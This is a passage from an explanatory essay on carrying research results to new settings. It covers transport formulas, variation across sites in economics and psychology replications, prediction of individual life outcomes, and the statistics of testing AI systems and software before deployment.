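| Effect in percentage points | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

Somebody who carried the figure of 8.4 straight over to the target city would expect more than twice the true benefit.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the drug has the same average effect on young people in both cities, and likewise for old people. Pearl and Bareinboim call this invariance. The cities can differ in any way that does not change the effect within an age group.

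Now suppose the drug does nothing until a liver enzyme activates it, and that some people lack the enzyme. Among those who have it, the effect is 12.5 points in the young and 2.5 in the old. In the studied city, 80 per cent of each age group have it, which gives the averages of 10 and 2 that the trial found. In the target city, only 20 per cent of each age group have it, so the average effect is 2.5 points in the young and 0.5 in the old. Since 20 per cent of the target city's population is young, the overall effect there is 0.9 points, whereas the formula using age alone gave 3.6.

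The researchers could not have learned this from the trial's results, because the results would have been the same whatever proportion of people in the target city had the enzyme. If they had known about the enzyme, they could have divided people by both age and whether they had it, and the same formula would have given 0.9. If the enzyme had been equally common in both cities, they could have ignored it.

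### One set of figures, two answers

Pearl and Bareinboim show that adjusting for every measured difference between populations can make a prediction worse. They imagine a trial that records people's language skills but not their ages. Language skill does not affect how people respond to the treatment, and is related to the response only because it is related to age.

Suppose that half the people in Los Angeles are young and half are old, and that the effect is 10 points in the young and 2 in the old, as before, so the average is 6. All the old people there are fluent, and none of the young are. The researchers find an effect of 2 points in fluent people and 10 in the rest. They then learn that 75 per cent of New Yorkers are fluent. They predict the effect in New York using the formula with fluency in place of age, and get 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 points.

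That prediction is correct if New Yorkers are more fluent because 75 per cent of them are old. But New York might have the same age distribution as Los Angeles, with half of its young people having become fluent early. The effect would then still be 6, and the researchers should have used the Los Angeles result unchanged. The fluency figures are identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ to tell which case applies.

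Circumstances that the treatment itself changes need different handling. For instance, a drug may reduce heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol. To carry that result to a new population, researchers need to know both people's cholesterol levels there before treatment and how far the drug lowers them.

Pearl and Bareinboim use diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects and markers point to each part of the mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the part works the same way in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that decides, for any such diagram, whether the effect in the target population can be calculated. If every part has a marker, we can learn nothing about the target from the experiment.

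### What the formula takes for granted

The main objection is that somebody has to draw the diagram first, which requires knowing where the populations might differ and, just as important, where they do not. This is usually the hardest thing to find out. Whewell made a similar complaint about Mill's methods. The designers in Bangladesh would have had no difficulty with the arithmetic of reweighting, but they would have needed to think of asking who bought and handed out the food.

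Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram of one population. They reply that nobody can justify carrying a result to a new population without such knowledge, whether or not they write it down. Writing it down lets other people criticise it. It also shows which facts matter, and in a complicated problem the procedure can show that some measurements are unnecessary.

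This is a good defence of the formula as a way of reasoning from assumptions, but it doesn't help people who don't know what they have left out. White learned about mothers-in-law by reading anthropology, and he recommends that evaluators spend at least a few days in the places they study. He and Steel are more useful than the formula here because they suggest where to look for missing circumstances.

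More trial participants make the estimates for each age group more precise, which is especially useful for groups that were rare in the trial. But if the trial included no old people, we would have no figure for them to put into the formula, however many young people took part.

### Putting limits on the error

Researchers who can't list every relevant circumstance can still ask how much error a missing one could cause. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) divides this error into two parts: how strongly the missing circumstance changes the treatment's effect, and how much its distribution differs between the trial and the target population.

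In the enzyme example, having the enzyme adds 12.5 points to the effect in the target city's young people and 2.5 in its old people, an average of 4.5 with 20 per cent of people young. The enzyme is 60 percentage points less common there than in the studied city. Multiplying 4.5 by 0.6 gives 2.7, the difference between the predicted effect of 3.6 and the true effect of 0.9.

An investigator who has never heard of the enzyme can use the same calculation in reverse. For an unlisted circumstance to reduce the predicted effect from 3.6 points to zero, its strength multiplied by its imbalance would have to equal 3.6. For example, it could raise the effect by 6 points and be 60 percentage points less common in the target city, or raise it by 12 points and be 30 percentage points less common.

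Comparing these numbers with those for age, a known circumstance, helps us judge whether they are plausible. Age changes the effect by 8 points and differs by 60 percentage points between the cities, which gives a product of 4.8 points. A missing circumstance three-quarters as important as age would be enough to wipe out the benefit. The investigator may find that reassuring if she thinks age is by far the most important influence on the drug's effect.

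The comparison can mislead her if the missing circumstance matters more than anything she has measured. This happened with TGN1412, where the similarities researchers had checked did not show how much the unchecked difference would matter. The method's tightest limits also rely on the simplifying assumption that the treatment's effect changes linearly with the missing circumstance. The paper recommends treating the results as a structured sensitivity analysis, which shows how the conclusion depends on the assumptions, rather than as exact confidence intervals.

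Asiaee, Pal, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, use a single number, Λ, to limit how far outcomes in the target population may differ from those of trial participants with the same measured characteristics. For each value of Λ, they calculate the narrowest range certain to contain the true effect, leaving aside sampling error. If the whole range is above zero, the treatment helps on average even in the worst case that value allows. In simulations, the ranges were as reliable as intended when the real difference stayed within the chosen limit. Investigators can't determine this limit from the trial, so they have to justify their choice on other grounds.

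Populations can differ in how many other people get the treatment. If a city trains a hundred unemployed people as electricians, most of them may find work. If it trains ten thousand, they will compete for the same jobs, and the average benefit could be much smaller even if the trainees are just like those in the first group. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Causal Inference Under Interference* (2025) extends earlier methods to populations where people are exposed to different amounts of it. Under the paper's assumptions, interference adds no error if the pattern of exposure is the same in both populations. The pattern often changes when a government expands a small pilot to a whole country.

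All these methods give a range instead of a single doubtful prediction, and the range is only as reliable as the investigator's judgement of what she might have missed. When researchers have tried the same treatment in many places, they can base that judgement partly on how much its effect varied across sites.

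## How far results in human affairs vary from place to place, 1987–2026

When researchers have tried the same treatment in many places, they can measure how much its effect varies. Some of the differences between their results will be sampling error. Heterogeneity is the real variation in the effect between settings, beyond sampling error.

### Ten thousand pupils in one district or in twenty

Suppose researchers want to know how much a tutoring programme raises test scores. They scale the scores so that the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average, is 1 among pupils in the same school district. The programme's true effect varies between districts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The researchers test the programme on 10,000 pupils in one district, tutoring half of them.

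With so many pupils the sampling error is only about 0.02, so they know the effect in this district very well. But this district may be unusual, typically by 0.2, and so may the next one. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the typical error in predicting the effect in a new district is

√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.28

If the researchers instead test 500 pupils in each of 20 districts, the peculiarities of those districts partly cancel out. The typical error is then

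√(0.2² + 0.2²/20 + 0.02²) ≈ 0.21

The same calculation works for other numbers of pupils and districts.

| Pupils tested | Districts | Typical error for a new district |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

Four hundred pupils spread over 20 districts are a better guide to a new district than a million pupils in a single district. But no design in the table reduces the error below 0.2, because that much comes from the new district itself, where nobody has tested anything.

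The researchers can reduce the unexplained variation only by learning why districts differ. Suppose class size accounts for three-quarters of the variance in the effect (the variance is the standard deviation squared). If they know the class size in the new district, the unexplained variance falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1. They could then adjust for class size with the transport formula, as for age in Los Angeles and New York. But they need results from many districts to discover that class size matters in this way.

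A report on the one large trial would probably give only the sampling error of 0.02, a fourteenth of the real uncertainty about a new district. Economists seem to have a related problem. In *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, Schorfheide and You (2025) used baseline studies to predict the estimates in later validation studies, and found that the reported uncertainty did not match how often the predictions came true.

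### Letters about electricity

The figure of 0.21 depends on the assumption that the 20 districts are a fair sample of the places where people will use the programme. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested this kind of assumption on a scheme covering 8.6 million American households. The company Opower sent people a two-page letter on behalf of their electricity supplier. The letter compared their use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized houses and suggested ways to save. By February 2013 Opower had begun 111 randomised trials with 58 suppliers.

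Conditions for generalising were unusually good, because the letters were much the same everywhere and the first ten trials covered 508,000 households in different parts of the country. In those trials the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent on average.

Allcott used the ten trials to predict the average saving at the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences between the households. One method predicted 1.67 per cent and another 1.92 per cent, but the actual average was 1.26 per cent. The adjustment behind the higher figure raised an estimate that was already too high, because homes with electric heating saved more and were more common at the later sites. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by 560 to 920 million dollars.

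Savings differed between sites by more than sampling error can explain. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, while their average standard error was only 0.18. But this variation alone would not have made the first ten sites so misleading, because ten sites chosen at random would typically have missed the overall average by about 0.14 points.

The first ten sites were unusual because suppliers had chosen to take part. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Many suppliers also began with customers who used a lot of electricity, and so had more to save, before extending the scheme to others. Allcott used recorded facts about the suppliers and their areas to explain just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites.

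Hospitals that run trials are unusual too. In the 1990s, two large trials supported an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. Use of the operation then nearly doubled, but Allcott cites research showing that significantly more patients died at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some of those patients.

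The first ten electricity trials still supported the weaker conclusion that the letters save some electricity. Estimated savings ranged from 0.50 to 2.63 per cent across all 111 sites, so this appeared to hold at every one, whereas a prediction of 1.7 per cent would usually have been too high. Allcott also found that trials at other sites were a better guide to a site's savings than non-experimental estimates from the site itself, which is a reason to keep running trials, but in more representative places.

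### From one development programme to the next

Programmes that share a name often differ much more than Opower's letters did. Conditional cash transfers, for instance, give poor families money if they meet conditions such as sending their children to school, but the amounts, conditions and agencies in charge vary. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, collected many results from such programmes to see how well some results predict others.

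Collins, in *Generalisability*, summarises the article, which covered 635 papers on 20 types of programme. Someone who used one study to predict whether a similar programme elsewhere would have a positive or negative effect would be right 61 per cent of the time in the median case, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A simple prediction of the size of the effect would typically be wrong by about 249 per cent. Vivalt's (2019) slides from the year before give somewhat better figures, with 67 per cent for the direction and an error of 215 per cent of the average effect.

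The figures behind these medians vary widely. According to the slides, people could predict the direction of the effect of bed nets on malaria, of cash transfers on school enrolment, and of text-message reminders on attendance at least 90 per cent of the time. For most effects of small loans and financial literacy training, their predictions would be only slightly better than chance.

The direction of an effect can be hard to predict even when results vary little from place to place. Suppose the true effects of two programmes both vary between places with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average effect is 0.2 for the first programme and 0.02 for the second, about 98 per cent of places will benefit from the first but only about 58 per cent from the second. The second programme's average effect is so close to zero that a small difference between places can reverse its direction.

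That may be part of the trouble with small loans. In 2019 the economist Rachael Meager analysed seven randomised trials of microcredit together and concluded that its average effects were small, perhaps negligible, and that about 60 per cent of the apparent differences between the trials came from sampling error. In Vivalt's whole collection, sampling error accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation. Vivalt prefers to measure how far results generalise by τ², the variance of the true effects between studies, which was 0.04 in the tutoring example.

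Places with similar results are not always equally predictable. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) returns to Meager's seven trials and tries to predict one country's result from the other six. Loans raised household revenues by almost the same amount in Bosnia and Morocco, 79.8 and 80.9 units. The other six countries gave some support to a prediction for Bosnia. Morocco resembled the other countries much less, so any prediction for it depended on assumptions that the evidence could not check. A policymaker who relied only on the average of the other six would not have seen this difference.

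Vivalt also looked for circumstances that explain the variation. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she controlled for study size. This matters because researchers often test a programme with a charity and then recommend it to a government.

Within each type of programme, she picked the one study characteristic that best explained the differences in results. In the nine studies of deworming's effect on children's weight, this cut the unexplained variance by about two-thirds, but with so few studies, some characteristic will almost always fit well by chance. In the 36 studies of cash transfers' effect on school enrolment, the best characteristic cut the unexplained variance by only about a fifth.

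Researchers who compare many countries can sometimes partly explain why results differ. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, so economists use the sexes of the first two to study how an extra child affects a mother's work. *From Local to Global* (2019) compares the results across many countries and years. They varied considerably, but information about individual families and about each country explained a meaningful part of the variation.

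The economist Rachel Glennerster thinks generalising is a much smaller problem than Vivalt does, and doubts Vivalt's way of measuring it, according to *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*. In 2017 Glennerster and Mary Ann Bates argued that policymakers should ask which general facts about behaviour produced a result, and whether local conditions let them have the same effect. Their advice resembles Cartwright's. A policymaker who follows it would trust some results far more than the median study in Vivalt's collection, but would first need to know why the programme worked, which one trial seldom shows.

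Results can also differ because journals publish some trials and not others. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, whom Collins quotes, examined "nudges", small changes such as simpler letters that encourage people to take up a service or benefit. In academic journals, nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two specialist American teams, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by trials that were too small. If they are right, differences in circumstances explain at most about 30 per cent of the gap.

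### Failed replications and hidden moderators

Psychologists had a similar argument after 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 studies. Only about a third of the repeats found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Many psychologists suspected that the results that failed to repeat were flukes. Others blamed hidden moderators, which are unnoticed circumstances that affect the result and that had differed between the original study and the repeat.

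Van Bavel, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility*, looked for evidence of such circumstances. Psychologists rated how much each of the 100 results was likely to depend on time, place and culture. Van Bavel's example, repeated in NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can’t Prove Anything*, is a study of how African Americans react to an employer that advertises a "color-blind" workplace. Reactions might well differ between Alabama in the 1960s and Atlanta in the 2000s. The results of a study of how people see abstract shapes should depend much less on time and place.

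The more context-sensitive studies were less likely to replicate. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

In *The association between “contextual dependence” and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar objected that Van Bavel and colleagues had combined two different fields. Of the 43 studies in cognitive psychology, which covers subjects such as memory and perception, 53 per cent replicated, compared with only 28 per cent of the 57 in social and personality psychology. The raters had also judged the social and personality studies to be more sensitive to context. Within each field, the correlation between sensitivity to context and replication fell almost to zero, at −0.04 in cognitive psychology and −0.08 in social and personality psychology.

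Inbar compared this to finding that people with beards are taller. Men are taller than women and more often have beards, so beards and height go together in a mixed group even if bearded men are no taller than other men. He accepted that cognitive studies might replicate better because context matters less to them. But the two fields differ in other ways too; for instance, cognitive psychologists more often compare the same people under different conditions. The ratings could not show which difference was responsible.

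Many Labs 2, which Richard Klein and colleagues reported in 2018, was a more direct test. It repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, testing each in about 60 separate samples. Fifteen findings replicated by the usual standard. The median effect size was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the repeats.

Few of the failed effects appeared in some of the 60 samples and vanished in others, as they should have if context explained the failures. The standard deviation of the true effect between samples seemed to exceed 0.2, the figure in the tutoring example, for only one of the 28 findings. For most, it was close to zero or about 0.1. Results differed little between online and laboratory testing, or between samples from Western, rich and educated societies and samples from elsewhere.

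If an effect averages 0.15 and varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.1, a laboratory where the true effect was 0.60 would be four and a half standard deviations above the average. Whatever made that laboratory so unusual would have to be nearly absent from 60 samples collected around the world. The original researchers much more likely had a small sample and a lucky result.

A test in many places can therefore count against a hidden moderator even if nobody has identified it. If 60 laboratories differ in many ways and still get similar results, those differences cannot matter much. This argument applies only to circumstances that varied among the laboratories. The participants in Many Labs 2 did short tasks, mostly on a computer, so an effect that exists only in longer or more personal encounters would not have appeared in any of the laboratories.

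Some of the original researchers had expressed concerns about the design of the Open Science Collaboration's repeats, naming circumstances that they thought mattered. Many Labs 5, which Charles Ebersole and colleagues reported in 2020, followed up ten of these cases. The team revised the designs, had experts review them before collecting data, and then tested the old and revised versions side by side, typically in six or seven laboratories. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the revised ones, so the revisions made almost no difference.

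People who repeat a study can make mistakes of their own. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) showed in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that replicators have enough freedom in design and analysis to make a real effect seem to disappear. *Sign congruence external validity and replication* adds that two studies must have essentially the same design before we can learn anything about their locations from a difference in their results. Many Labs 5 reduced both problems by fixing its analysis in advance and using the same designs in several laboratories.

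Later estimates also suggest that results often depend less on the place and the people than on the method, at least in this kind of research. In 2024 Felix Holzmeister and colleagues compared 70 multi-laboratory replications, 11 projects in which teams tested the same hypothesis with different designs, and five in which different analysts used the same data. They found fairly little variation between populations and much more between designs and between analysts, though they warned that the estimates were very uncertain. A psychologist who wants to know whether a result holds generally may therefore learn more by testing the idea in a new way than by repeating the same task in another country.

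### When a missing circumstance is a real explanation

A dispute about smiling shows how researchers can test whether an unnoticed difference in circumstances explains why results differ. In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile, than when they held it between their lips. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with almost 1,900 people and found practically no difference.

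Strack pointed out that the 17 laboratories had filmed their participants, which he had not done, and suggested that a camera makes people less attentive to their own feelings. Others could test this by adding or removing the camera, and in 2018 Tom Noah and colleagues did so with 166 people. They found the effect only when there was no camera, but the difference between the two conditions fell just short of statistical significance.

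In a larger project, Nicholas Coles and colleagues then tested 3,878 people in 19 countries without openly filming them. They reported in 2022 that people felt somewhat happier when they copied a smile or deliberately moved their faces into one, but that the evidence for the pen method was inconclusive. The camera explanation may be wrong, but it led to a useful experiment.

If Strack had said only that something must have differed between the laboratories, nobody could have checked it, as with Hume's unexplained stopped clocks. Explaining a new result by a difference in circumstances is also more convincing if researchers name the difference before they see the result, because two laboratories always differ in enough ways that one can be found afterwards.

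Researchers can also measure, from the start, characteristics likely to change an effect. In 2024 Antonia Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues tested several well-known effects on decisions in one in-person group and ten online panels, with more than 11,000 people. The effects did vary substantially between groups. The team explained this largely by differences in attentiveness, knowledge, experience and reasoning ability, which researchers usually leave out. People who paid little attention to a text, for example, could hardly respond to its wording. Someone planning to use such a text elsewhere could measure attention there first.

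### Particle physics and psychology

In 1987 the statistician Larry Hedges tested whether results agree better in physics than in the study of people. He compared 13 reviews of research in particle physics with 13 in psychology and related subjects. The physics reviews combined measurements of quantities such as the masses and lifetimes of particles, while the others combined studies of questions such as whether a teaching method works.

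Hedges used the Birge ratio, which compares the disagreement between results with the errors the researchers reported. To calculate it, we divide each result's distance from the weighted average by that result's standard error and square the answer. We then add up the squares and divide the total by one less than the number of results. If the results differ only through sampling or measurement error of the size reported, the ratio should be about one.

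The average ratio was 2.11 in particle physics and 2.09 in the social sciences. By this measure, results in the two fields were about equally consistent, and in both they disagreed more than the reported errors could explain.

But very different amounts of disagreement can produce the same Birge ratio. Suppose two physicists measure a particle's lifetime as 100.0 and 100.2 units, each with a standard error of 0.1. The ratio is 2, although the figures differ by only 0.2 per cent. If two psychologists find effects of 0.2 and 0.4, also with standard errors of 0.1, the ratio is again 2, although one effect is twice the other.

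Physicists, for example, still disagree about how long a free neutron survives. Experiments that count decays in a beam of neutrons give an average of about 888 seconds, while those that trap neutrons and count the survivors give about 878. The gap is several times larger than the reported errors, and many physicists suspect an unidentified problem in one of the methods, comparable to a hidden moderator. Even so, using either figure to predict the other would give an error of only about 1 per cent.

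The Birge ratio also rises when trials get larger, even if the true differences between places stay the same. In the 1980s the American government tested its job training programmes at 16 sites. With an average of about 270 people at each site, the economists James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith could not rule out that the training had the same effect everywhere. Allcott's sites averaged about 77,000 households each, and their energy savings would have a ratio of roughly six. Trials that large reveal differences that small ones miss, so the ratio doesn't show that the effects of energy letters vary more from place to place than those of job training.

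Hedges's comparison is therefore a good reason to stop treating agreement within the stated error as the mark of a hard science. It doesn't show that a result in psychology carries over to a new setting as well as one in physics. The 26 reviews were also a small selection, and if psychologists left failed studies unpublished, the published results would have looked more consistent than the full set. Ranking whole subjects also hides differences within them. Vivalt, for example, found that the effect of bed nets on malaria was far easier to predict than the effect of financial training.

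### Predicting individual lives

A larger project tested how well researchers could predict what happens to particular people, rather than average effects. The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents, through repeated interviews and tests. Before the data collected at age 15 became public, Matthew Salganik and colleagues invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at that age, including the child's school grades, whether the family had suffered material hardship, and whether it had been evicted.

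In 2020 Salganik and colleagues reported on the predictions of 160 teams, many of which used complicated machine-learning methods. The organisers gave the teams 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine, and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The teams then predicted the outcomes for families whose outcomes they had not seen.

They scored each set of predictions by R², on which predicting the average for every family scores about 0 and perfect predictions score 1. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than it would have been from predicting the average every time. A simple four-variable statistical model that the organisers had built for comparison did almost as well as the best entries.

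Thousands of facts about each family therefore left most of the differences between families unexplained. The teams may have used the information badly, since about 2,100 families with known outcomes are very few for learning how 12,942 variables relate to those outcomes. The data may also have lacked the information that mattered. Whatever method they used, the teams tended to make similar errors for a given family. This suggests that information was missing, although having too few families to learn from could also have led to similar errors across methods.

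In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, set out how these sources of error fit together. The average squared error of a prediction has two parts:

average squared error = variation among people with identical records + average squared gap between the prediction and the true average for people with those records

More families or a better method can reduce the second part, but no method can reduce the first using the same records. The first part is often called irreducible error, which is misleading because it may shrink when somebody records something new. For example, if two children have identical records but only one has an undiagnosed reading disability, a test at age nine would help explain why their grades differ.

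To find out what the survey had missed, the team interviewed members of 40 of the families. They concluded that the survey had left out some relevant facts and recorded others only crudely. It could not have included some others, because they happened after the last interview used for the predictions. When a child is twelve, for example, a parent may lose a job, or the child may make a friend who changes how hard she works. Someone making a forecast when the child is nine can at best know how likely such events are.

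The interviews show that all these kinds of error are plausible, but not how large each one is. To measure the variation among families with identical records, researchers would need many such families, but with 12,942 variables, hardly any two will match.

More data can help predict some outcomes. In 2024 Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on records of health, work and income covering the whole Danish population. They tested it on a sample of people aged 35 to 65, about half of whom had died within four years. The model correctly predicted who had died or survived about 78 per cent of the time, better than existing methods. But people who die of an illness often have a long medical record by then, and there may be no comparable record of what is about to change a teenager's grades.

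For a few social outcomes, researchers can get closer to measuring how much results still vary when the starting conditions are the same. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which 14,341 people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs on a website and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to eight separate groups, where they could see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. The songs were the same in every group and the people were alike on average, but the hits differed. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another, because early downloads attracted later ones.

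A forecaster who knew more about the songs still could not have predicted which group would favour that one. She would have needed to know who arrived first in each group and what they would choose, and even that might not have been enough. Researchers can't restart a child's life eight times, so they still don't know how much of the error in the Fragile Families predictions better information could remove.

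## From testing to deployment in AI systems, 1993–2026

A developer can run the same AI system on thousands of test cases in an afternoon, whereas nobody can restart a child's life. AI testing is therefore a good place to ask how much a very large number of cases can establish.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company wants to know how often its customer-service chatbot gives dangerous advice. It picks *n* cases at random from the situations the chatbot will meet in use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company can set an upper limit on *p* by finding the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

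(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statisticians' rule of three, a company that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. But if the 3,000 cases are 30 questions, each reworded a hundred times, they may provide little more evidence than 30 cases, for which the upper limit is about 10 per cent.

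Now suppose that a tenth of real conversations take place in circumstances the tests never sampled, perhaps because the customers write in a language the testers did not use. For all the tests can show, the chatbot might fail in every one of those conversations. The guaranteed limit is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.1%

| Clean tests | Limit if the tests cover all use | Limit if they miss a tenth of use | Limit if they miss a thousandth of use |
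|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10.09% | 0.20% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10.01% | 0.11% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10.00% | 0.10% |

Running a thousand times as many tests hardly lowers the upper limit on the failure rate if the tests still leave out a tenth of use. The company would gain far more by testing the chatbot in the omitted language, where even 300 tests without a failure would lower the limit from about 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

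The 10 per cent is a worst case, and the company may have good reasons to expect better. If it knows enough about the chatbot to be sure that no more than 2 per cent of conversations in the missing language go wrong, the overall limit falls to about 0.3 per cent. The company would need evidence other than the 3,000 tests to be sure of that 2 per cent figure.

In computer science, distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and the cases it is later used on. The commuter who timed her drive in summer and relied on the result in September had the same problem.

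### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced both difficulties long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, civil aircraft were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a program was that reliable.

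They assumed an observer who starts with no opinion about how often the program fails. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, she should give it a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours without failing. When *t* equals *t*₀ this is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours is as likely as not to fail within the next 1,000. Laplace's rule gives almost the same answer, since after a long run of successes there is about an even chance of another run as long. To give a program an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

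A tester could manage with less testing if she had strong reasons to trust the program beforehand. But Littlewood and Strigini found that if she can test for only a thousand hours and wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failure, she essentially has to believe that it will before she starts.

In other branches of engineering, people can often learn about ordinary conditions from harsher ones. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal one. Software has no comparable measure of stress, because particular combinations of events make it fail. A program can handle a heavy workload but crash on one unusual input. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They wrote that nobody at the time could test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability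 in a different one, which is the problem of transportability applied to machines.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate on United States roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is the figure the rule of three gives. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers and the company wanted to measure their death rate to within 20 per cent, it would need about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

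Measuring the rate of less serious events takes far fewer miles because they are more common. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read from the report's graph that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that this held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" that human drivers face. A million miles on dry Californian roads would not show how the cars perform in snow.

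### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only the absence of failures. Testers can learn more if they also measure how close the system came to failing, much as an engineer can measure how far a beam bends without breaking it.

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can often calculate the chance of a given harmful answer even if the model has never produced it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues used the most dangerous prompts in a small sample to forecast how dangerous the worst prompts would be in a much larger sample.

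Suppose that among 100 test prompts, the worst has a one in ten million chance of producing instructions for making a poison. Among 1,000 prompts, the worst has a one in a million chance, and among 10,000, a one in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of ten million prompts will have a one in a hundred chance. The testers can predict this risk even if none of their 10,000 prompts has ever produced the instructions.

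Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities did grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increased. They used this pattern to forecast several kinds of unwanted behaviour for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. This is a large improvement on simple counting, but it depends on users writing the same sorts of prompt as the testers. The forecasts could also fail if the pattern does not continue that far, as happened to the philosophers who misjudged the suction pump.

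Developers also want examples of rare failures so that they can correct them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding realistic examples without generating responses at random until one turns up. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline that collects real examples by ordinary sampling, then trains the model to produce more like them. For the rarest behaviours, the main difficulty is collecting those first examples.

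### Equal scores from different models

Two systems can do equally well in every test but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about the same on the usual tests but rely on different patterns in the data.

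They illustrated the idea with an epidemic. Suppose patients with one disease are infectious for ten days and each infects 0.2 people a day at first. Patients with another are infectious for two days and each infects 0.6 people a day at first. Patients with the first disease recover at a rate of 0.1 a day, so the number infected initially grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a day. For the second, the growth rate is 0.6 − 0.5, which is also 0.1. The two epidemics look the same in the early weeks, but in a simple mathematical model about 15 per cent of the population has the first disease at its peak, compared with about 1.5 per cent for the second.

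A small study of how long patients stay infectious would show a health official which epidemic she faced, but more precise counts from those weeks would not.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in working systems. In one experiment, they trained several versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The versions did about equally well on new photographs from types of camera included in the training data, but their scores differed much more on photographs from a type that was not included.

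A hospital with that camera could not use the ordinary test scores to choose the best version, however many photographs the scores were based on. It would have to test the versions on its own camera or find out which features of the pictures each one relied on. Underspecification therefore makes distribution shift harder to deal with, because one version's performance in a new setting may be a poor guide to how another, seemingly identical version will perform there.

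### One model, two scores

Sometimes testers can name the circumstance that changes a result and measure its effect. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. It had run the model with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test and control, among other things, what the model can carry over from one move to the next.

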